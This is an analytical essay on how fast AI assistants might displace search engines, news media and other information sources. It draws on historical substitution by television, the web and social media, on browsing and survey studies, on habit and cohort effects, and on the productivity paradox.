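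With these corrections, the two editions were substitutes. Gentzkow estimated that removing the website would have raised the paper's print readership by about 27,000 a day, or 1.5%. The effect is small given that the website offered many of the same articles free. People in 2003 mostly read the website at a desk, so it could not yet replace a newspaper on the train.

Comparing people who use chatbots for news with people who don't has the same problem, because people who follow the news most closely are the most likely to use chatbots for it. They probably use more news sources than average, and would do so even if chatbots were replacing some of those sources.

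### Television, newspapers and radio

Commercial television began in the United States in 1941, but World War II delayed its spread. Only about 9% of homes had a set in 1950. More than half did by 1954, and 87% did by 1960. In 1959 Elmo Roper's polling firm began asking Americans where they usually got most of their news about what was going on in the world. People could name more than one source.

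| Named as a source of most news | 1959 | 1963 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 51% | 55% | 64% |
| Newspapers | 57% | 53% | 50% |
| Radio | 34% | 29% | 21% |

Television passed newspapers as a source of news in 1963. That was 22 years after the first commercial broadcasts, 15 years after the networks started nightly news programmes in 1948, and about nine years after television reached half of homes. By 1963 nine homes in ten had a set, but 53% of people still named newspapers as a source.

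The Roper surveys probably overstated television's importance as a news source. A trade body for broadcasters commissioned them, and the question's wording steered people towards world events and away from local news, which newspapers covered in more detail. Research using viewing diaries around 1970 found that about half of American adults watched no national evening news programme in a typical fortnight, while nearly four in five read a newspaper on an average weekday. People can name television as their main source because they hear about the biggest stories there, and still spend more time with a newspaper.

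Weekday newspaper circulation rose from about 54 million copies in 1950 to a peak of about 63 million in 1984, 21 years after television took the lead in the Roper surveys. But the number of households almost doubled over the same period, so circulation fell from about 120 copies per 100 homes to about 75. A publisher watching only total circulation would have seen no harm from television for four decades.

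Television can't explain all of that fall, since people were also moving to suburbs and taking jobs that left less time to read. Its uneven spread allows a better test. American regulators stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952, so some cities got television years before others. Gentzkow's *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006) compares these cities and finds that newspaper reading and radio listening dropped sharply where television had arrived.

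The kinds of use that people gave up fit displacement theory fairly well. People read evening newspapers at the time of day when they could now watch television. These papers outsold morning papers by about three to two in 1950, but by 1990 morning papers outsold them by almost two to one, partly because many evening papers had switched to mornings. Radio suffered sooner. In the 1950s its evening comedies and dramas lost their audience and many of their stars to television, which offered the same entertainment with pictures. In the Roper surveys, radio lost 13 points between 1959 and 1972 and newspapers lost seven.

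Radio survived by doing things television couldn't, such as providing background music and company for drivers. Figures for 45 countries and territories in the Reuters Institute's *Different reasons why television, newspapers, and radio are losing their news audiences* (2026) imply that about 21% of people get news from the radio every week, compared with 13% from a printed newspaper. A heavy early loss of use is therefore a poor guide to which medium will eventually shrink the most.

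### Online news and social media

News organisations began publishing on the web in large numbers around 1995. In December 2008, 40% of Americans told Pew that they got most of their national and international news from the internet, and 35% named newspapers. Television was still far ahead at 70%. The internet had taken about 13 years to overtake newspapers on this measure.

The internet took about 25 years to overtake television as Americans' preferred source of news. In 2018, Pew found that 44% preferred to get news from television and 34% online. In 2020, 52% preferred digital devices and 35% television. Television was still ahead of any single online channel, because the 52% was split among news websites and apps, the largest at 26%, and search engines, social media and podcasts.

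Newspapers have many uses, and the web took over these uses one at a time. The newspapers' first big loss was advertising. Classified advertisements for jobs, cars and flats earned American newspapers nearly $20 billion in 2000 but only about $6 billion in 2009. A searchable website is better for finding a flat than columns of small print, and it cost the advertiser little or nothing. Readers of news and opinion left more slowly.

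Social media began to reach the general public between 2004, when Facebook started, and 2006, when Facebook opened to everyone. By 2018, more Americans often got news from social media than from printed newspapers (20% against 16% in Pew's survey). In the 2026 Digital News Report, 22 years after Facebook started, social media and video networks led both television and news organisations' own sites for the first time across all the markets the report covers.

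| New medium | Counted from | What happened | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, US | 1941 | More people named it than newspapers for most of their news, 1963 | 22 years |
| Online news, US | 1995 | More people named it than newspapers for most of their news, 2008 | 13 years |
| Online news, US | 1995 | More people preferred digital devices to television, 2020 | 25 years |
| Social media, US | 2004 | More people often got news there than from print, 2018 | 14 years |
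| Social media and video, 48 markets | 2004 | Weekly reach for news passed television and news sites, 2026 | 22 years |

The intervals range from 13 to 25 years, but they end with different events. The last two are based on how many people use a source rather than which one they rely on most, so a forecaster can't average them with the others. ChatGPT is four years old, and about 1% of people name assistants as their main source of news.

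Growth explains less of social media's lead than one would expect. Press Gazette (2026) sets the figures for 2021 beside those for 2026:

| Weekly use for news | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 64% | 52% |
| News websites and apps | 63% | 51% |
| Social media and video networks | 56% | 54% |

Social media took the lead even though its own reach fell by two points. A Fisher–Pry plot of social media against television would still look like a healthy substitution, because the ratio between them rose from 0.88 to 1.04. The share of people who call social media their main source also rose, from 22% to 30%. Some of that rise may come from people who like social media more than they did, and some from people who dropped the source they used to prefer.

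For its chapter on shrinking audiences, the Reuters Institute asked people who had not used a source in the past week whether they had ever used it weekly. It defined adoption as the share of people who had ever used the source weekly, and retention as the share of that group who still did.

| Source of news | Ever used weekly | Of those, still use weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 79% | 66% |
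| Radio | 53% | 39% |
| Printed newspapers | 49% | 27% |

Television's decline comes mainly from people who stopped watching, while newspaper use is also low because half the population never took them up. The survey answers depend on people remembering old habits correctly, and they don't show where former users went, or whether they went anywhere. Among people who had given up television news, 9% no longer used any of the sources in the survey, including chatbots. A forecaster who counts every viewer lost by television as a gain for a newer source will therefore overestimate the newer one.

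### Household browsing after ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from records of browsing on home computers. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses data from Comscore, a company that gives a panel of American households free software and similar rewards for letting it record their browsing. The data cover more than 200,000 households between 2021 and 2024. For 42,886 of them, the main comparisons are between each household's browsing in 2024 and its browsing in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

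Simply comparing households that use ChatGPT with those that don't would be misleading. Someone who has just lost a job may start using ChatGPT to write applications and also spend more time on job sites, without one causing the other. Blank and colleagues therefore looked for something that made some households more likely to adopt ChatGPT but was unrelated to recent events in their lives.

Blank and colleagues used households' browsing in 2021 to measure their exposure to ChatGPT. A language model listed five main activities for each website and judged which of them ChatGPT could do or help with. Wikipedia scored five out of five, Google three, YouTube one and Facebook none. Households that had spent more of their time on sites scoring four or five were later more likely to try ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, 20% of the most exposed third had used it, compared with 12% of the least exposed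 third. The researchers then estimated the effect of ChatGPT from the part of its use that this earlier browsing predicted, a method economists call instrumental variables.

Their score comes close to what displacement theory needs, which is a statement in advance of the purposes that the old and new media share. The score involves some hindsight, because the researchers based their list of ChatGPT's uses on records of what people had asked a chatbot, but its browsing data all predate ChatGPT.

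The study measured shares of browsing time, not visits. The table gives the estimated effect of using ChatGPT, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published statistics.

| Type of site | Change in share of browsing time | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Search | −17.7 points | −34 to −2 |
| News | −3.9 points | −6 to −1 |
| Education | +5.3 points | −3 to +13 |
| Information | +3.5 points | 0 to +7 |
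| Games | +9.9 points | +3 to +17 |

Search and news lost share, and games gained it. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT let people finish useful tasks faster and spend the saved time on leisure. Their estimate for what they call information sites is the opposite of what displacement theory predicts, though it is only weakly significant.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Google and Bing took up about 16% of all browsing time in 2021, so search's share of browsing time couldn't have fallen by 17.7 percentage points in the average household. The estimate describes households whose earlier browsing led them to ChatGPT, and they may have searched far more than average. But the same method implies that a household's total browsing time more than tripled when it adopted ChatGPT, which is hard to believe of many households.

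A smaller share of a much larger total doesn't have to mean less time, either. Blank and colleagues found no change in the time spent on productive sites as a group, but their estimate is uncertain enough to fit anything from a halving to a doubling. The study is good evidence that searching became a smaller part of what these households did online, but it can't show how many searches they gave up, and it leaves out phones.

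The records also show that in the half-hour around a visit to ChatGPT, households spent a larger share of their time on Google than similar households that never used ChatGPT, by 16 percentage points. They used Wikipedia unusually little in the same half-hours. People seem to have used ChatGPT alongside Google for the same tasks and in place of Wikipedia.

ChatGPT accounted for only 0.4% of all browsing time in the panel at the end of 2024, and about 2.5% among households that had ever tried it. An assistant can take substantial use from older channels while its own share of people's time stays small, because one question can replace several searches and the pages they lead to. A forecaster who tracked only time spent would therefore miss some of the shift away from older channels.

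### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, users posted about 108,000 questions there. In December 2024 they posted about 25,000, a fall of more than three quarters.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't account for the whole decline. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) estimated its effect by comparing Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early version was less useful. Relative to these, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Experienced and inexperienced users both posted less, and the remaining posts were rated no higher than before, so the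 lost posts were not just trivial questions.

Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen (2024) also found that Stack Overflow lost traffic and questions, especially on topics ChatGPT handled well, but that Reddit's programming communities discussing the same topics showed no comparable decline. Burtch, Lee and Chen suggested that social ties protected the Reddit communities. People who go to Reddit for company or to hear what others think of a new tool aren't looking for what ChatGPT offers.

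Wikipedia has lost much less. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported that page views by people had fallen by about 8% in recent months compared with the same months of 2024. It found this only after improving its bot detection, because automated visits had inflated the earlier counts. The foundation blamed AI, search engines that answer questions on their own pages, and younger people's use of social video. It did not estimate the effect of each, and only the first two involve AI intermediaries.

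Blank and colleagues cite Lyu and others (2025), who found that views fell most for the Wikipedia articles most similar to what a chatbot would write. That helps separate the effect of AI from causes that would affect all articles alike. But an earlier study by Neal Reeves, Wenjie Yin and Elena Simperl (2024) found that Wikipedia's traffic grew after ChatGPT's release, though more slowly in languages whose speakers had access to it. The loss seems to have come late and remained small, at least up to 2025. Many of Wikipedia's readers arrive from search engines, so some may have been reading AI summaries of its articles without choosing to use an assistant.

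### Which habits fall first

Programmers' questions have fallen by far the most. An assistant answers in seconds, while on Stack Overflow a person might wait hours and be told off for repeating someone else's question. Programmers can also test an answer by running the code. Speed matters in most uses of assistants, but few other kinds of question have answers that are so quick to check.

Searching for facts and explanations comes next. Blank and colleagues cite work by Padilla and others (2025) showing that people who took up assistants made fewer informational searches, while their navigational searches held steady. In a navigational search, a person types the name of a bank or an airline to get to its website, so an assistant's explanation is no use. Search engines will keep many users for this reason alone, which also explains how total Google queries can grow while people take some kinds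 of question elsewhere.

Surveys suggest the same order. People who use AI for information told Simon and his colleagues that they had cut back on search engines more than on news. Someone who opens a search engine already has a question and can put it to an assistant in the same words. Much news reaches people who haven't asked anything, because the television is on or a story turns up in a feed. People usually have to know that an event has happened before they can ask an assistant about it. News organisations will therefore probably lose audiences for background and explanation before they lose them for first reports of events.

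News sites can also lose visits even if readers still start looking in the same place. University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports data from the analytics company Chartbeat on more than 2,500 news sites, which received 33% less traffic from Google search in November 2025 than a year earlier. In the United States the fall was 38%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). AI summaries are an obvious possible cause.

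In the same data, traffic from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles that people see without searching, fell by 21%. AI summaries of search results can't have caused that, so Google's choices about what to show, or weaker interest in news, must also account for some of the drop in search traffic. In the same report, 280 media leaders expected search traffic to fall by 43% over three years. That is about 17% a year, roughly half the previous year's rate.

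## From occasional use to main source

A forecast of how many people will use AI assistants doesn't show how many of them will come to treat an assistant as their main source. One way to measure that step is to divide the share of people who name a channel as their main source by the share who use it every week. Across the Reuters Institute's 48 markets, 10% of people get news from chatbots weekly and 1% call them their main source of news, a ratio of about one in ten.

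This figure is imprecise because a published 1% can stand for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the ratio could be as low as one in 20 or as high as one in seven. In the American figures from Haner, 15% get news from chatbots at least sometimes and 1% prefer them, a ratio of about one in 15. Most of the evidence on this ratio is about news, because regular surveys don't ask about main sources for other kinds of information.

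### How the ratio changed for older sources

Social media also had a low ratio when it was newer. Across 26 countries, the Reuters Institute (2016) found that 51% of people used social media for news each week and 12% called it their main source, a ratio of 0.24. By 2026 the figures for 48 markets were 54% and 30%, a ratio of 0.56. Weekly use rose by only three points in ten years, while the share who called social media their main source more than doubled. A forecaster who tracked only weekly use would have concluded that social media had stopped growing in importance.

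The table shows weekly use and main sources for the United States alone, because the list of countries changed. The main-source figures for 2015 come from *Reuters’ Digital News Report Finds Social, Mobile on the Rise* (Price, 2015), and the later ones from *Digital News Report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025). The 2025 main-source figures for television, news sites and print are averages of the published figures for each age group, weighted by group size.

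| US source of news | Weekly, 2015 | Main, 2015 | Ratio | Weekly, 2025 | Main, 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 64% | 40% | 0.63 | 50% | 35% | 0.70 |
| Social media | 40% | 11% | 0.28 | 54% | 34% | 0.63 |
| News sites and apps | – | – | – | 48% | 23% | 0.47 |
| Print | 23% | 5% | 0.22 | 14% | 3% | 0.21 |

Social media's ratio more than doubled and nearly caught up with television's. Some of the rise may be artificial, because the Institute changed its sampling in 2021 and now counts video networks together with social media. Television's ratio rose although its audience shrank, probably because the people who stopped watching were mostly those who had never relied on it. Print's ratio is as low as social media's was in 2015, so a low ratio can belong to a source people are abandoning or one they have just discovered.

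The ratio also depends on how many sources people use. Someone may use five sources in a week but can name only one as their main source, so when people drop some of the five, the average ratio of the rest must rise. Between 2021 and 2026, the combined weekly reach of television, news sites and social media fell from 183 points to 157. That alone would have lifted social media's ratio from 0.39 to about 0.46, a little under half of its actual rise to 0.56. Assistants could also become more people's main source partly because those people stopped using other sources.

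The ratio also does not rise everywhere as a medium ages. In 2016, 12% of people in Denmark and 7% in Japan called social media their main source. By 2025 the share was no higher than 12% in either country, while in Brazil it had risen from 18% to 35%. Forecasters therefore need to know what makes people depend on a source as well as how long it has existed.

### Repetition and settings

Psychologists use "habit" for something people do with little thought when a familiar situation prompts it. In *How are habits formed* (2010), Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked 96 volunteers to pick a simple action, such as eating fruit with lunch, and do it once a day in the same situation for 12 weeks. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic the action felt. Among those whose ratings followed a clear curve, the ratings rose quickly at first and then levelled off. These volunteers took a median of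 66 days to get close to the plateau, with a range from 18 days to a projected 254.

If habit formation depends on the number of repetitions, someone who opens an assistant every day could form a habit in about two months, while someone who opens one weekly would need more than a year. By 2026, 28% of people in the Reuters Institute's six countries used an assistant daily. Many of them have had enough time to form a habit, yet hardly anyone names an assistant as a main source of news. This is probably because a habit is tied to the situation in which a person repeats it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help whenever a spreadsheet goes wrong has a strong habit, but waking up and wondering what happened overnight won't trigger it.

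In *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits* (2005), Wendy Wood, Leona Tam and Melissa Guerrero Witt followed students who moved to a new university and asked about their exercise, newspaper reading and television watching. Students tended to keep a habit if the new setting resembled the old one. If it didn't, they acted more on their intentions. A new home, job or device is therefore a chance for people to change where they get information.

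Smartphones gave social media a regular moment in the day. In a 2016 Reuters Institute comparison of people who used several online routes to news, 28% came across news mainly through social media on a smartphone, compared with 22% on a computer. In the United States, 48% of people who began the day's news on a smartphone went first to social media and 23% to a news site or app. The phone has since replaced radio and television as the usual start to the day for most people under 55, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* (2025). People already had phone routines when assistants arrived, so assistants have to take over an existing moment in the day.

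Many people who use chatbots for news do so after hearing the news elsewhere. Their most common use is asking a follow-up question, at 42%, and this ranked first in 33 of the 45 markets where the Reuters Institute asked. Getting the latest news is less common, at 35%, though it ranks first in Taiwan and South Korea, where many people already read news on aggregators. If people use an assistant mainly to follow up on news, it can reach a large audience and still be almost nobody's main source. That could change if assistants sent people news unasked, for example in a morning briefing.

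### Defaults and friction

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. Hunt Allcott and colleagues measured its effect on web search in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), a field experiment with American desktop users. When they made Google users actively choose a search engine, Microsoft's Bing gained only 1.1 percentage points of market share. They also paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and 33% of them preferred to keep using it afterwards. When they switched people's default from Google to Bing, many never switched back.

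The choice screen had little effect, which suggests that the effort of changing a setting was not the main reason people stayed with Google. Many had a low opinion of Bing that improved with use, and many paid no attention to which engine they were using. If assistants are similar, people who have to choose one for each question will switch slowly, but a phone maker could switch many people at once by changing what opens when they type a question.

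Assistants built into existing products can reach older people who would not go looking for one. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of AI use, 59% of people aged 18 to 24 had used an assistant in the past week, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. ChatGPT, which people have to seek out, accounted for most of that gap. The gap was smaller for Google's Gemini and minimal for Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI, and the Reuters Institute attributes this to their place inside products people already use.

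Less friction makes people more likely to try a channel and lets them use it more often. It can also keep down the share of users who make the channel their main source, because a free source attracts more occasional users.

### Trust among users and non-users

Trust is higher among chatbot users (44%) than non-users (17%), but this does not show that assistants will spread as people come to trust them. Trust may lead people to try chatbots, or using chatbots may build trust. People who tried chatbots and distrusted them may also have stopped, leaving the more trusting ones as users. Or something else, such as youth or enthusiasm for technology, may make people both more trusting and more likely to use chatbots.

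Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. In 2025, 18% of Indians in the survey used chatbots for news weekly and 44% were comfortable with news made mostly by AI, compared with 3% and 11% of Britons. The Reuters Institute finds that use and trust are more closely related for chatbots than for social media. It suggests this is because people choose to ask a chatbot for news but often come across news on social media while doing something else. That is plausible, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether trust or use came first. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or change some people's trust in an experiment and see whether their use changed.

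The figures do put a rough limit on how much greater trust could increase use. If 10% of people use chatbots for news each week and 44% of those users trust them for it, then 4.4% of the population both use and trust them. Another 15.3% trust them but don't use them (17% of the remaining 90%). So about 22% of the people who trust chatbots for news use them, compared with 7% of everyone else. Even if trust caused this whole difference and everyone came to trust chatbots, weekly use would rise from 10% to only about 22%.

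Social media became a main source without winning much trust. In 2015, people in six countries rated it the least reliable of the sources they were asked about, and even people under 35 doubted its accuracy, according to the Reuters Institute's *Television remains the number one source of news in most markets*. Yet the share who depended on it more than doubled over the following decade. Forecasters should not assume that doubts about accuracy will keep assistants from becoming a main source, or that better accuracy will make them one.

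### Cohort replacement and newspapers

A population's habits can change even if no individual's do. Older people die, younger people with different habits reach adulthood, and the average shifts. Demographers call this cohort replacement. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period.

Newspaper reading is the best-known case among the media. *The Newspaper Business*, a column in the American Journalism Review, describes a 2000 analysis by Wolfram Peiser of the University of Mainz that blamed falling readership on cohort replacement. The book *Is Voting for Young People?* explains that most people have either formed a daily newspaper habit by voting age or never will, and that those who have it usually keep it for life. As fewer young adults formed the habit, readerships aged in many countries.

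Generational replacement explains only part of the decline in newspaper reading. Nieman Lab reports that each cohort of Americans read newspapers less than the one before, and that reading also tended to fall within each cohort as its members aged. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey fits this pattern better than it fits the idea of a lifelong habit, since only 27% of people who had ever read a newspaper weekly for news still did. Some of those who stopped may have moved to the paper's website. Thurman and Fletcher point out in *Has Digital Distribution Rejuvenated Readership?* that earlier studies of age and newspaper use left out online editions.

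Younger people also seem to keep their news habits for less time. Among people who have ever watched television news weekly, 71% of those aged 35 and over still do, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 34. The two age groups are equally likely to have ever used news websites or apps weekly, but the share who still do is ten percentage points lower in the younger group. The Reuters Institute concludes that young adults are unlikely to grow into their parents' habits. Young adults may therefore switch from older sources to assistants more readily, but they may also be more likely to stop using assistants.

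### How much replacement adds to AI use

Replacement changes the average slowly, because few people enter or leave the adult population in a year. If adult life lasts about 60 years, roughly one adult in 60 is replaced annually, or 1.7%. A range of 1% to 2% covers most countries. The yearly change in a channel's reach is then

ΔP = r(e − d) + (1 − r)w

where r is the share of adults replaced, e is reach among those who enter adulthood, d is reach among those who die, and w is the average change among everyone else. The first term is the effect of replacement, and the second is the effect of living adults changing what they do.

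In 2026, 17% of the youngest adults and 5% of the oldest used chatbots for news each week. If people entering the adult population use them at the first rate and people leaving it at the second, replacing 1% of adults a year would add 0.12 points to weekly use, and replacing 2% would add 0.24. Actual weekly use rose three points, from 7% to 10%. That leaves 2.8 to 2.9 points, more than 90% of the growth, from adults who changed their behaviour.

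The result is similar for assistants in general. The gap between the youngest and oldest age groups was 39 points in 2025, which implies that generational replacement adds 0.4 to 0.8 points a year. Weekly use in the same six countries rose by 17 points over the following year.

These calculations treat people who turn 18 as typical of the youngest age group and people who die as typical of the oldest. That probably understates the effect of replacement, because the oldest group in such surveys includes many people in their fifties and sixties, who use assistants more than people in their eighties. But even if 25% of new adults used chatbots for news, nobody who died did, and 2% of adults were replaced each year, replacement would add only half a point a year. The published figures are rounded, so the true rise was between two and four points, which doesn't change the conclusion either. The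 calculations also ignore migration and people who aren't online.

Generational replacement can also only raise use across the whole population to the level of its youngest members. If nobody changed habits after reaching adulthood and every new cohort resembled today's, weekly use of chatbots for news would level off at 17% after about 60 years. In 2025, 3% of people aged 18 to 24 named a chatbot as their main source of news. A forecast that assistants will become most people's main source because the young already use them therefore assumes that young people will use them very differently than they do now.

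Generational replacement does matter when the gap between generations is large, as it was for newspapers. Daily newspaper reading among American adults fell from about 70% in the early 1970s to a little over 40% in the late 1990s, or about one point a year. With a gap of 50 points in reading rates between the people who were dying and the young adults replacing them, a turnover of 1.5% of adults a year would account for 0.75 points a year, which is most of that decline.

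### Age, period and cohort

The gap between 17% and 5% could be an age effect, meaning that young people use chatbots for news because of their stage of life, for instance because they are students. In that case, they may do so less as they get older. The gap could also be a cohort effect, meaning that young people have formed a habit they will keep. Period effects come from events that affect everyone at once, such as the release of a better assistant.

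The replacement arithmetic holds only if the whole gap between younger and older people is a cohort effect. If it is an age effect, today's young users will use assistants less as they get older, new young users will take their place, and replacement will not raise overall use. Some people in the newspaper industry made the opposite mistake, according to Nieman Lab. They expected young Americans to start reading newspapers once they bought homes, had children and paid taxes, but most never did.

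More data do not remove the problem entirely, because age equals the calendar year minus the year of birth. Suppose use changes by *a* points for each year of age, *p* points for each calendar year and *c* points for each later year of birth. Adding one to *a* and *c* and subtracting one from *p* leaves every prediction the same, so survey data alone cannot determine all three. Researchers have to add an assumption, for instance that one of the effects is zero.

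Following the same cohorts over time still shows how much people change during their lives, whatever the cause. The Reuters Institute published people's main sources of news by age group in 2016 and again in 2025. People aged 18 to 24 in 2016 would mostly be in the 25 to 34 group in 2025, so those two groups can be roughly compared.

| Age in 2016 | Age in 2025 | Social media | Television | Other online news |
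|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 25–34 | 28% to 38% | 24% to 23% | 36% to 26% |
| 25–34 | 35–44 | 17% to 30% | 29% to 27% | 40% to 29% |
| 35–44 | 45–54 | 12% to 24% | 37% to 35% | 35% to 29% |
| 45 and over | 55 and over | 6% to 15% | 51% to 48% | 23% to 25% |

In every cohort, the share naming social media as their main source rose by 9 to 13 points, while television's share fell by only one to three. Had each cohort kept its 2016 habits, about 17% of people would have named social media in 2025. The actual figure was about 26%, up from 12% in 2016, so replacement explains about five of the 14 points and conversion the other nine. Television's share fell from about 41% to 35%, or seven points before rounding, and replacement explains most of that fall, roughly five points.

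The later survey covers 48 markets instead of 26, and many of the added markets are in regions where people rely heavily on social media, which exaggerates the conversion. But the contrast between columns is large. Among people who were under 45 in 2016, the growth of social media matches the loss of other online news much more closely than the loss of television. People seem to switch easily between sources on the same device, but much less easily away from a source they use at its own time and place.

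### What a majority would require

People can use assistants on the same phones they use for search engines, websites and social media, so users of those sources could switch quickly. Television viewers are likely to switch more slowly. If the share of people who call television their main source of news keeps falling by about three quarters of a percentage point a year, it will still be around 27% in 2035. For most people to name an assistant as their main source by then, more than two thirds of everyone else would have to do so.

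No source is that dominant now. Television was the most commonly named main source across all markets in 2025, at about 35%. If assistants had the same ratio of main-source use to weekly reach as television has in the United States (0.70), they would need to reach 71% of the population weekly for news before half named them as their main source. Their reach was 10% in 2026. It would get to 71% around 2047 if it kept rising by three points a year, and in 2032 if it kept growing by the same percentage as in the past year.

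The ratio would also have to rise from 0.10 to 0.70. Social media's ratio rose by about 0.03 a year between 2016 and 2026, and at that pace assistants would need almost 20 years, until the mid-2040s. To match social media's present position, with 30% naming it as their main source, assistants would need a ratio of 0.56 at a similar reach, which would take until about 2040. A forecast of a much earlier date for news therefore needs a reason to expect dependence on assistants to grow faster than dependence on social media did, such as phone makers changing their defaults.

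Assistants could become most people's main source sooner for information in general than for news. In the six countries, 38% of people used AI to get information each week in 2026, and the share has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate it would pass 71% in the 2029 survey. A majority could not name an assistant as their main source before then unless the ratio of main-source users to weekly users were higher than television's. No survey has measured this ratio for all kinds of information, but it is probably higher than for news, because much news reaches people without their asking a question.

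## The productivity paradox and slow reorganisation

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a *New York Times* book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Stand-Up Economist, *Solow's computer age quote*). Economists call it the productivity paradox when a technology is widely used but does not yet show up in productivity statistics. Forecasters often cite this paradox to argue that AI's large effects will take decades. Whether the same delay applies to where people look for information depends on what caused it.

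Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined, so it doesn't rise just because firms buy more machines. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, gives the American figures behind the paradox. Between 1948 and 1973, labour productivity grew by 2.9% a year and TFP by 1.9%. After 1973 the rates fell to 1.1% and 0.2%, even though firms were buying more and more computers.

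### Four explanations

One explanation for the paradox is that statisticians missed the gains. Measured output leaves out the value of software that makes work more pleasant and of an airline's 24-hour booking line. But measurement errors can explain a slowdown in productivity growth only if they grew after it began. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports a test of this by the economist Zvi Griliches. The sectors with the least reliable output figures, such as finance and other services, grew from about 50% of private output in 1947–69 to 60% in 1969–90. That shift accounts for less than 12% of the fall in labour productivity growth.

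Another explanation is that firms had too few computers for them to matter much. In growth accounting, the standard method for splitting growth among its sources, an input's contribution is its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. David quotes estimates by the economist Daniel Sichel for 1987–93. Computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and grew by 17% a year, and software earned 0.7% and grew by 15%. Their combined contribution was 0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15, or about 0.26 percentage points of growth a year. Oliner and Sichel (1994) found that adding software and the people who run computers could roughly double the contribution of hardware, but the total was still small. This explains why computers didn't speed growth up much, but not why TFP growth collapsed.

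Sceptics argue that the gains were always going to be smaller than advertised. Triplett describes waste in corporate computing, citing a newspaper report that firms abandoned 42% of their technology projects before completion and noting the time workers lost relearning software after each upgrade. Gordon (2000), in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions*, argued more broadly that computers matter less than electricity or the car, because computing power became so cheap so quickly that each further increase was worth little to its users.

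The remaining explanation is that the gains were real but late, because firms had to reorganise first. Paul David, an economic historian, had argued this since 1989. He thought the explanations were compatible, since a long reorganisation would produce waste and new products that statisticians struggle to measure.

American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, estimates that information technology contributed about 0.7 percentage points a year before then and more than double that in the late 1990s. But Gordon found no acceleration in TFP growth in the 88% of the economy outside durable manufacturing, the sector that makes computers. The faster growth faded after about 2004. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues later examined the claim that computers had resolved the paradox.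 They found that where output per worker rose faster in computer-intensive factories, it was because employment fell even faster than output.

### Rebuilding factories around the motor

David's evidence for a delay came from the electrification of American factories. The shares below come from his work, David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), and *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a Faster, Please! newsletter that draws on David's 1990 article.

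| Date | Electricity in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1881 | Thomas Edison introduces central generating stations |
| About 1889 | Motors supply under 0.5% of mechanical power in factories |
| About 1899 | Motors supply roughly 5%, and 3% of homes have electric light |
| 1904 | Motors supply 11% |
| 1919 | Motors supply just over 50% |
| 1929 | Motors supply nearly 80% |

Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, and by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the decade before in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

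In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The first owners to electrify kept this arrangement and replaced the engine with a motor. Many then moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for a cluster of machines. This saved some energy, but the building and the order of work stayed the same.

The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without shafts and belts, factories no longer needed heavily braced walls or several storeys. Managers could place machines in the order materials passed through the plant, and repair one department without stopping the rest. Firms got more output from the same workers and cheaper buildings.

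Owners waited because it was unprofitable to scrap factories that still worked. Electricity also remained fairly expensive until regional utilities built large power stations and connected them over wide areas, which brought rates down sharply after about 1914. The investment boom of the 1920s then let many firms build new plants designed for unit drive.

Electricity was only part of the reason for the surge. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, rose to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier. Firms responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. Crafts cites an estimate by David and Wright that unit drive added 2.4 points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing during the 1920s. Growth had risen from 0.5% to 5.3%, so unit drive explains about half of the increase.

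### Is there a general law?

Triplett doubted that electricity was a good guide to computers, because their prices fell at such different rates. The price of computing power fell more than two-thousandfold in its first 45 years, while electricity hardly got cheaper in its early decades. Electricity therefore went mainly to new uses at first, such as factories far from a river, while mills with water wheels kept them. Computers, by contrast, replaced mechanical calculators almost at once. By this reasoning, a free AI assistant should also take over existing uses early, because nobody saves money by keeping the old method.

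David replied that the price gap was smaller than it looked. Real electricity prices fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Sichel's price series for computer services, which includes software, fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993. David also found that the two technologies spread at similar rates. The share of factory power from motors that drove machinery directly grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, and computers' share of the services of business equipment grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997.

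David himself warned against reading much into such matches, which he thought were probably coincidences. His history supported only the claim that by 1990 it was too early to be disappointed in computers. It did not show that a productivity surge must come, or when.

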